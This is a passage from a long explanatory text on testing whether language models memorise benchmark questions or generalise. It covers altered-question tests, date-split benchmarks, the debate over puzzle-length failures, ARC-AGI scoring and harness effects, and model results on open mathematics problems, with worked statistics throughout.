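Few outsiders can search a developer's training data for leaked test questions, but anyone with access to a model can test it on altered questions. An altered-item test compares a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on versions changed so that recall no longer helps. A model that was recalling answers should score lower on the changed versions, while one that has the ability should score about the same. The comparison is valid only if the changed questions require the same ability and are equally difficult. This is hard to ensure, and most disputes about these tests are about whether the changes met that condition.

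### One question, altered five ways

The first question in the test set of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she earns each day. The altered versions below were invented for illustration.

| Kind of change | What the question becomes | Correct answer |
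|---|---|---|
| None | Janet's ducks, as above | $18 |
| New names and numbers | Omar's hens lay 23 eggs; he eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest at $3 each | $36 |
| Irrelevant clause | As the original, but two of the eggs she sells are smaller than usual | $18 |
| Changed rule | As the original, but all numbers, including the answer, are in base nine | $17 |
| Changed requirement | As the original, but give her takings for a week | $126 |
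| Fresh replica | A baker makes 30 rolls, drops two, gives eight to a school and sells the rest at 50 cents each | $10 |

Unaltered questions can also separate memory from generalisation if they appeared after the model's training data ended.

These changes rule out different kinds of memory. New numbers make the old answer useless, but a model that has learned the recipe "subtract twice, then multiply" will still get Omar's takings right. This is the distributional contamination described in the previous section, and it is a problem only if the test is supposed to show more than knowing the recipe. Switching to base nine rules out more, because the model has to override a habit that almost all of its training text reinforced, but it also makes the question harder for nearly everyone. In general, larger changes can show more about generalisation, but they make us less sure that the difficulty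 stayed the same.

Wrong answers can also suggest memorisation. A model that answers $18 to the weekly version may be repeating the answer to the original question, although a person who overlooked the word "week" would make the same mistake.

### Grade-school mathematics, rewritten

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, tested for memorisation with a new version of the GSM8K benchmark. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched GSM8K in features such as the number of steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw five problems, only one of them from GSM1k, they picked it out about 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets therefore gives a fairly direct estimate of the exposure gap, since the sets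 differ in little except that no model could have trained on GSM1k.

Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that scores about 80%, the gap between two sets of this size has a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's own text also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and even the models with the largest gaps solved many of the new problems.

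Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* later that year. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. GPT-4o lost less than a point, while some small open models lost up to about nine. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, because a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 3.6 points.

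The best-known result came from adding an irrelevant clause to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. On questions with clauses like this, accuracy fell by about 65 points for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

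Those drops are far too big to be chance, but they aren't very good evidence that models memorised answers. The added clause doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that had memorised the answer would still have been right. A habit of using every number seems a more likely cause, since nearly every number in a school mathematics problem is needed. Some pupils would presumably subtract the small kiwis too. Without testing people on the same questions, it is hard to say how much of the drop is specific to models.

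GPT-4o already scored about 95% on these templates in 2024, so stronger models have almost no room to show a difference. Testing a recent model this way requires harder original questions.

### Working against habit

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took the changed-rule approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They picked 11 tasks that models of the time did well on and altered an assumption behind each. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also gave each model simple questions about the new rule, such as which number follows another in base nine, to see whether it had understood the rule.

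GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in the other bases. Its scores on the altered tasks were usually still well above chance, so it was doing more than reciting. Models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. If the altered tasks were difficult only because they weren't in base ten, we wouldn't expect base 16 to be easier than base 9. This suggests that how often a model has seen a procedure matters, but it is little evidence of whether the model had memorised particular sums.

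RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026) applies the idea to 16 newer models, using 150 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. The models must write their solutions in an artificial language, which a program generates by replacing Python's vocabulary with a different one for every problem. The top score is 88%, which is strong evidence that at least one model can learn an unfamiliar notation from its prompt and use it accurately.

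Most of the other models did poorly. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 70% in ordinary Python and 0.7% on the core test. Only two of the 16 models had what the project calls a "learning tax" below 15%. The most common failure for 14 of the models was a "Python leak", which RosettaBench treats as the clearest sign of memorisation over learning. I think it's a sign of habit, like turning on the wipers in a rented car when you meant to signal. The test may also miss some memorisation, because the contest problems are public and a model could recall a published Python solution and then translate it.

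### New wording and missing answers

Changing only the wording should be safer, since the answer and the knowledge needed stay the same. Reddy and Karmakar took this approach in their small test of six older models. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. One version was a paraphrase, and the other described the people or things in the question without naming them.

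The average combines very different results from individual models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 points on those and 8.9 on the paraphrases. Memorisation can't explain a gain. It might be luck, or GPT-4o might find its own wording easier to follow, in which case the rewriting favoured it over the other models. The largest drops by subject were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, but each subject had only about 17 questions. The overall averages are also inconsistent. Averaging by model gives 61.5% on the original questions and averaging by subject gives 66.0%, although both give 54.5% on the indirect versions, so the drop is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

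Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a more drastic change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. A model that can reason through the case should be able to reject the other options, but one that has learned to associate certain symptoms with a certain diagnosis will no longer have that diagnosis to choose.

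All six models tested did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3 70B's by about 38. On a 68-question test, Llama's drop amounts to 26 questions, far more than chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six, which is borderline even if there were no questions it got right only after they were altered.

The altered questions are probably harder than the originals, though. A student who recognises pneumonia when it is on the list may be less confident that none of four diagnoses fits, because ruling out every option takes more knowledge than spotting the best one. The study shows that the models' scores depended heavily on having the right answer among the options. That matters in medicine, where doctors aren't given a list to choose from, but the study doesn't show how much of the dependence came from having seen the questions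 before.

### Changing a programming task

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published the coding benchmark MaxxBench on 20 October 2026. They built it from DeepSWE, an existing benchmark whose tasks involve substantial changes to a software project. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes the benchmark's 113 tasks as original, with no published solution for an agent to look up. DeepSWE therefore avoids the most obvious weakness of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have published solutions.

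Lo and Lo modified 89 of these tasks by changing either the requirements or the agent's starting code, and updated the official solution and tests to match. One change requires filenames to be in lowercase. Many agents scored much lower on the modified tasks, and Lo and Lo concluded that developers had tuned models to familiar tasks.

The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two of the newest models on both versions of all 89 tasks, using the same harness. Each model had four attempts at each original task and two at each modified version. Each score is the share of attempts that passed.

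| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The replication paper suggests that frontier models may be overfitting, meaning they fit the benchmark so closely that their gains don't carry over to other tasks. This is plausible for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it had recalled hidden test rules on another benchmark. But the score drops alone support another explanation about equally well.

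### Two explanations for the same drop

The modified tasks may simply be harder. Suppose that neither model remembers anything, and that each modification adds one more thing to get right. Suppose also that, on tasks where it would otherwise have succeeded, either model gets this extra thing right 82% of the time. The expected scores on the modified tasks are then

Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0.838 × 0.82 = 68.7%

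DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0.758 × 0.82 = 62.2%

The measured scores were 68.0% and 62.5%, so a single assumption about difficulty can account for both drops to within a point, without any memorisation. I picked 82% because it fits these scores, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

Memorisation can also be made to fit. Suppose the modified tasks are exactly as hard as the originals, and that a model has memorised solutions to a share m of the originals. If those memories neither help nor hurt on the modified versions, then

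original score = m + (1 − m) × modified score

Solving for m gives 49% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the models always fail altered versions of memorised tasks because they submit the old solutions, m equals the drop in score, which is 15.8% and 13.3% respectively. If memorisation explains the drop, Kimi K3.1 Pro had memorised between about a sixth and a half of the tasks. That is a lot for tasks written from scratch, although a developer could have trained on them once they were available. Testing whether the model can recite the tasks might show whether it memorised them.

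The similarity of the two drops also doesn't show whether harder tasks or overfitting caused them. Harder tasks would probably lower both models' scores, but two developers who trained for the same popular benchmarks could also have ended up with similar amounts of overfitting.

Running the original tests on failed attempts can't establish that an agent relied on memory. An attempt that passes them has solved the old task instead of the new one, but an agent that had never seen the original could produce the same result by ignoring the instruction about lowercase filenames.

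### What 89 tasks can resolve

Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop is 2.5 points larger than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, and it would be tempting to conclude that Kimi is the more overfitted of the two. The sample is much too small for that. Four attempts at 89 tasks make 356, and two make 178. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop would be

√( 0.838 × 0.162 / 356 + 0.680 × 0.320 / 178 ) = 4.0 points

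The same calculation for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gives 4.3 points. Each drop therefore has a 95% interval of about ± 8 points, so both are probably real. For the difference between them, the standard error is

√( 4.0² + 4.3² ) = 5.9 points

and the interval is 2.5 ± 11.5. The data are compatible with Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop being 14 points larger than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, or 9 points smaller.

These figures are rough. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but using the same tasks for both versions and both models makes it smaller. Calculating the net effect would require the task-by-task results. Even if reusing the tasks halved the variance, the interval would be about ± 8 points. Under the simple assumptions, it would take about 1,900 tasks to resolve a difference of 2.5 points.

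### A comparison that could decide

A better test needs someone who has never seen the original tasks. If that person or model also does worse on the modified versions, the modified versions are harder, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Subtracting it from the drop of the model under suspicion leaves an estimate of what exposure contributed:

effect of exposure = (original − modified), exposed model − (original − modified), unexposed comparison

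Economists call this a difference in differences and use it, for example, to estimate the effect of a new law by comparing the change in a state that passed it with the change in a neighbouring state that did not. If an unexposed model fell by 14 points on MaxxBench, added difficulty would seem to explain almost all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 15.8-point fall. If the unexposed model didn't fall at all, nearly all of the 15.8 points would need another explanation, and memorisation or benchmark-targeted training would be the obvious candidates. With only 89 tasks and this number of attempts, the method would miss an effect much smaller than about 11 points.

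The calculation assumes that the change would have lowered both models' scores by the same number of points if neither had seen the original questions. This is doubtful when their scores are far apart. A change that halves each model's odds of success lowers a score of 83.8% by 11.7 points, to 72.1%, but lowers a score of 75.8% by 14.8 points, to 61.0%. Researchers should therefore compare a model with another model or people of similar ability, or check whether the conclusion holds in both odds and percentage points.

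One good comparison would be to have programmers who haven't seen DeepSWE attempt some tasks in the original form and others in the modified form, assigned at random. This would be expensive because the tasks are long, but it would measure the change in difficulty without any worry about training data. People and models may find different changes difficult, so a model would be a useful second comparison.

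Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a natural choice for comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newer model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro three days after MaxxBench was published, so much of its training is unlikely to have used the modified tasks. Running Kimi K3 on both versions would show whether the extra training widened the drop in score. But if Kimi K3 had already trained on DeepSWE, subtracting its drop from the newer model's would hide some of the effect of that training.

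Testers also need to choose their changes before they see any scores. Someone who tries ten kinds of change and publishes the one with the biggest drop will find a drop even if none of the changes matters. If the ten drops are independent and each has a standard error of 4 points, the largest would average about 6 points by luck alone, by the previous section's formula for the best of many results. Angulo and colleagues also want the changes fixed in advance. They treat a difference beyond chance as "evidence, not proof", which is about right for a test without a comparison group.

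The builders of a new benchmark could do even better by writing two versions of every task at the start, tossing a coin to decide which to publish, and keeping the other secret. The two sets would then differ in average difficulty only by chance. Apart from that, if a model later did worse on the secret versions, it would be because the others were public.

### Questions newer than the model

Splitting a benchmark by date can help separate memory from generalisation without altering the questions. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared. An evaluator can compare a model's score on problems from before its training data ended with its score on later ones. The model may recall older problems from training, but the later ones could not have been in its training data unless a contest reused an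 old problem.

The DeepSeek coding models in that study did much worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023, around the end of the period their training data covered. If the later problems had been harder, other models' scores should have dropped at the same point, but several stayed fairly steady across those months. This comparison is also a difference in differences, which is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison for a single model. A stronger test would compare several models with different cut-off dates to see whether the drop moves with the date.

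It can be hard to tell whether a test problem is newer than a model's training data, because developers often don't say when that data ended, and post-training can add much newer material than pre-training did. Once the next generation of models has trained on the newer problems, the evaluator needs another batch, and scores may differ between batches because one is harder than the other.

### What a drop allows one to conclude

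If a model's score falls on altered questions by more than chance would explain, the original score overstates how well the model does on them. Someone choosing a model may not need to know the cause. A company whose programmers often change the requirements of familiar tasks should probably give more weight to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 68.0% on the altered questions than to its 83.8% on the originals. Attributing the drop to exposure to the original questions requires a comparison that accounts for difficulty, or direct evidence such as the model reciting those questions.

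A lower score on altered questions also doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability. That score measures how well the model generalises to changes of that kind and size. Both models in the replication passed more than 60% of their attempts at modified versions of long programming tasks. They were unlikely to have seen those versions before, so memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the result.

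If a model's score doesn't drop on the altered questions, that is good evidence that the score didn't depend on recalling the exact originals, provided the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a drop that matters. With only 89 tasks, a drop of five points could easily fail to reach significance. The model may still have seen the original questions, because a model that remembers an answer and can also work it out will do well on both versions. It may also have learned the template well enough to handle new names and numbers but not a new rule. A steady score on reworded exam questions also gives little reason to expect the same score on a job that nobody has written up as a question.

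## Can models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Altered test questions are usually close to the originals, so they measure how well a model handles small changes. Problems can also differ from the training examples in larger ways, and a system that handles one kind of difference may fail completely at another. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni demonstrated this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained small neural networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, then tested them on commands they hadn't seen.

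Lake and Baroni trained neural networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. The networks got over 99% right when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set, so that they were new but of a familiar type. The best score was about 21% when the commands required longer action sequences than any in training. In another test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, alongside phrases such as "walk twice" and "run twice", and were then given "jump twice". They scored about 1% on new combinations like this one, although every part was familiar.

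Language models have since overcome these particular failures. Denny Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 that an OpenAI model scored at least 99% on every version of the test when prompted to break each command into smaller ones. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the same model scored only 16% on the longer commands. Learning a new rule during the test is even more demanding, for example working out what an invented verb means from two or three examples.

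### When the puzzles get longer

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on longer versions of familiar problems in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), using four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The paper caused a long argument. One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

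On the smallest puzzles, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, did no better than similar models that don't. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of space left. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

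Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, but the simulator counted attempts at them as failures. Under the puzzle's restrictions, six pairs of people can't cross a river in a boat that holds three. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit in a model's output, and found that models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and it contained mistakes.

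The objection that some puzzles were impossible is clearly right, though the models also failed a three-pair version that can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about limited output space is weaker. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disk solution needs roughly 10,000 of the 64,000 available, and the models were already failing before the puzzles reached around 13 disks, where the tokens would run out.

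Some of the collapse may come from small slips. If a model knows the method and gets each move right with probability p, it completes the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If the probability of getting each move right is p = 0.999, the chance of solving the puzzle without a slip is 97% for five disks, 88% for seven, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. However, slips don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

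In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers excluded the impossible ones, but still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when solving it in stages. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They had a small model work out one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is better evidence of reliable execution than of planning.

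The original scores therefore reflected both faults in the test and 2025 models' real difficulty carrying out long procedures without mistakes. The scores are poor evidence for any general limit on reasoning.

### Following the rules of an invented language

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this view: that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model writes. They described the rules of invented languages to the models in English, with no examples of correct output. Following the rules produced very unusual text, so a model that relied on familiar patterns should have done badly.

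The team tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without its chain of thought, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and a Llama 3 base model without post-training. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models had to write either a story in a language made from these pairs or an ordinary English story that ignored them. The rare pairs made up 56.6% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical invented-language story and 0.2% in its English one, so seeing the pairs in the prompt can't by itself explain why GPT-4o used them. For the Llama model, the difference between the two conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

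The models also had to add an irrelevant verb, ending in "-qw", after every verb in a text. When also told that the new verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, the models chose less similar verbs. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where nearby verbs are usually related.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending changes the meaning. In another, the answers consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On that task, Qwen with its chain of thought had a median similarity score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

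These exact matches are the best evidence in the study. Many of the other translation results show only that outputs were closer to the answer key than random strings were. On the easier task, a model could achieve this by copying odd endings from the prompt, but copying would not work when the prompt and the answer had no characters in common. The researchers also searched eight training corpora for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

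The study makes the strong parrot view very hard to defend. It has less bearing on weaker versions because, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge, almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. The models had to combine familiar ideas, such as tense and word order, but the prompt spelled out the rules for doing so. Most of the models did much worse when the answers looked less like English.

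### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that beats every human at Go after millions of practice games may be no good at anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

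intelligence = average over tasks of G / (P + E)

G is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the solution the system could not have got from its training examples. P is its priors, the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs a tenth as much knowledge and experience in total, that system scores ten times higher.

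Nobody can calculate this number in practice, because Chollet defined the terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and there is no general method for finding that length. He therefore released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge.

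The grid puzzles measure less than the definition covers. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that evaluation on them ultimately depends on whether the output is correct, which is a measure of skill. A solver can also get the right grid from the wrong rule. Claas Beger and colleagues found in 2025 that models solving similar puzzles often described rules based on superficial features, and did so more often than people. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses the same concern by examining whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related tasks.

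It is also unclear when to start counting experience. If pre-training counts, language models have had far more of it than any person. If it doesn't, a model that practised on a million similar puzzles will seem to learn a new one almost instantly. The same problem arises with people, because evolution and childhood prepared them for puzzles about objects. Efficiency matters when the work keeps changing or there is little data to learn from, but a hospital that needs help reading scans may not care how many scans a model trained on.

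### From 3% to 95.8%

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark series and an annual contest. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to the foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

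In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and later released a different version of o3.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 had scored 3% on it. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

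The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation publishes 25 games and keeps 110 private, 55 of which it uses to test commercial models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

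A model's score depends on how few actions it takes. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

with limited extra credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

This makes the percentages easy to misread. A model that scores 70% might have failed many of the levels, or completed all of them with about 19% more actions than people needed. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

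### The same model, 30 points apart

No model the foundation tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored more than 0.5%. The low scores were partly due to how the foundation's harness handled memory. After each action, the harness kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the model's private reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded by defending the use of the same setup for every company's models as the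 fairest comparison.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores, one with its standard harness and one with an adapter that uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it. The table gives both scores for the private test games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
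| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) gives 81.2% in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% is from the foundation's list of results. The harness isn't named there, but the scores evidently come from the adapted one where available.

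The adapter lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as someone using it in an ordinary product would expect, but gives it no information about the games. The standard score measures how well a model plays when it can remember only what it writes down. This compares models fairly under the same restriction, but it probably understates what they can learn from a game. The ranking can also change with the harness, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard one and loses to it on the adapted one.

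OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the comparison because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The best models' scores on the standard harness went from under 1% to between 70% and about 80% in eight months, so changes to the harness can't explain most of the progress.

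ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, the model also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Counting actions comes much closer to measuring efficiency as Chollet defines it than counting correct grids does, but it leaves out the thinking behind each action. Testing the model cost about $340 per game, while the people in the study earned about $13 for each game they attempted.

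Some harnesses do supply a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. The team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, which inflates the score somewhat but can't account for a rise from 13.3%.

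Such gains don't always carry over to other games. In the foundation's early tests, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Training for a public format

Developers can train a model for a specific benchmark even if the test set is secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one method, in which a developer repeatedly has a model invent new grid puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the hidden test puzzles may differ little from ones the model has already solved.

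The foundation believes that leading models had such training for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score.

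Specialised systems can score well in the contest. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than ten times o3's 2025 score. A model that small is unlikely to have much general ability.

High scores on the grid puzzles also did not guarantee success at the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games may require other abilities, such as exploration and long memory, but the 81.7% was still a poor measure of general learning ability.

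To make ARC-AGI-3 harder to train for, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones and checked that no short program could solve two of them at once. Anyone can still build similar games, and developers have had since March to do so. OpenAI says the settings it changed in the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't show what the model was trained on.

Even a player with that practice has to learn something new in each game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model and no training on the test games. Its agents try a few actions, write down the rules they have confirmed or rejected, and consult those notes later. The system's designers knew the format, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind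 of task. But it usually worked out the rules of the test games without being given them.

Games outside the series provide a useful check. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is a single run, and the training data probably covered much of the strategy because the game is a sequel to a popular one.

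### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved problem is a good test of generalisation because a model can't have memorised the answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form four such pairs as the corners of a square, or five as two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed δ above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

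A single success could be one lucky hit among thousands of attempts, so it helps to know how many problems a model tried. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. But about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project.

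The 9% amounts to hundreds of new results, far too many to dismiss as flukes. It isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because "progress" covers a wide range and nobody can say how hard an average open problem is.

These results rule out recall of the answer if the problems really were open, which needs checking. In October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the model had found existing solutions in papers that the person who maintains the list of problems didn't know about. This doubt doesn't apply to the unit distance result, because the conjecture was famous and most experts believed it.

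A new proof can combine known methods in a new way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a result about prime numbers, numbers divisible only by themselves and 1. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and the model helped to lower it to 186. The improvement might come from a new idea or from more skilful use of known tools, and the new bound alone isn't enough to tell which. Much human mathematics also combines known methods, so the possibility that the model did the same is a reason to specify the type of generalisation, not to deny that there was any.

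Models may also succeed by trying many approaches. When a model is given only a single prompt, no one can steer it towards the answer, but it can still run a very long search. Search works especially well in mathematics because a wrong proof contains an error that a checker can find. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics offers both. Hundreds of solved problems are therefore strong evidence of generalisation within mathematics, but weaker evidence about work where mistakes take months to show up or people disagree about what counts as success.

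### Inventing a training method

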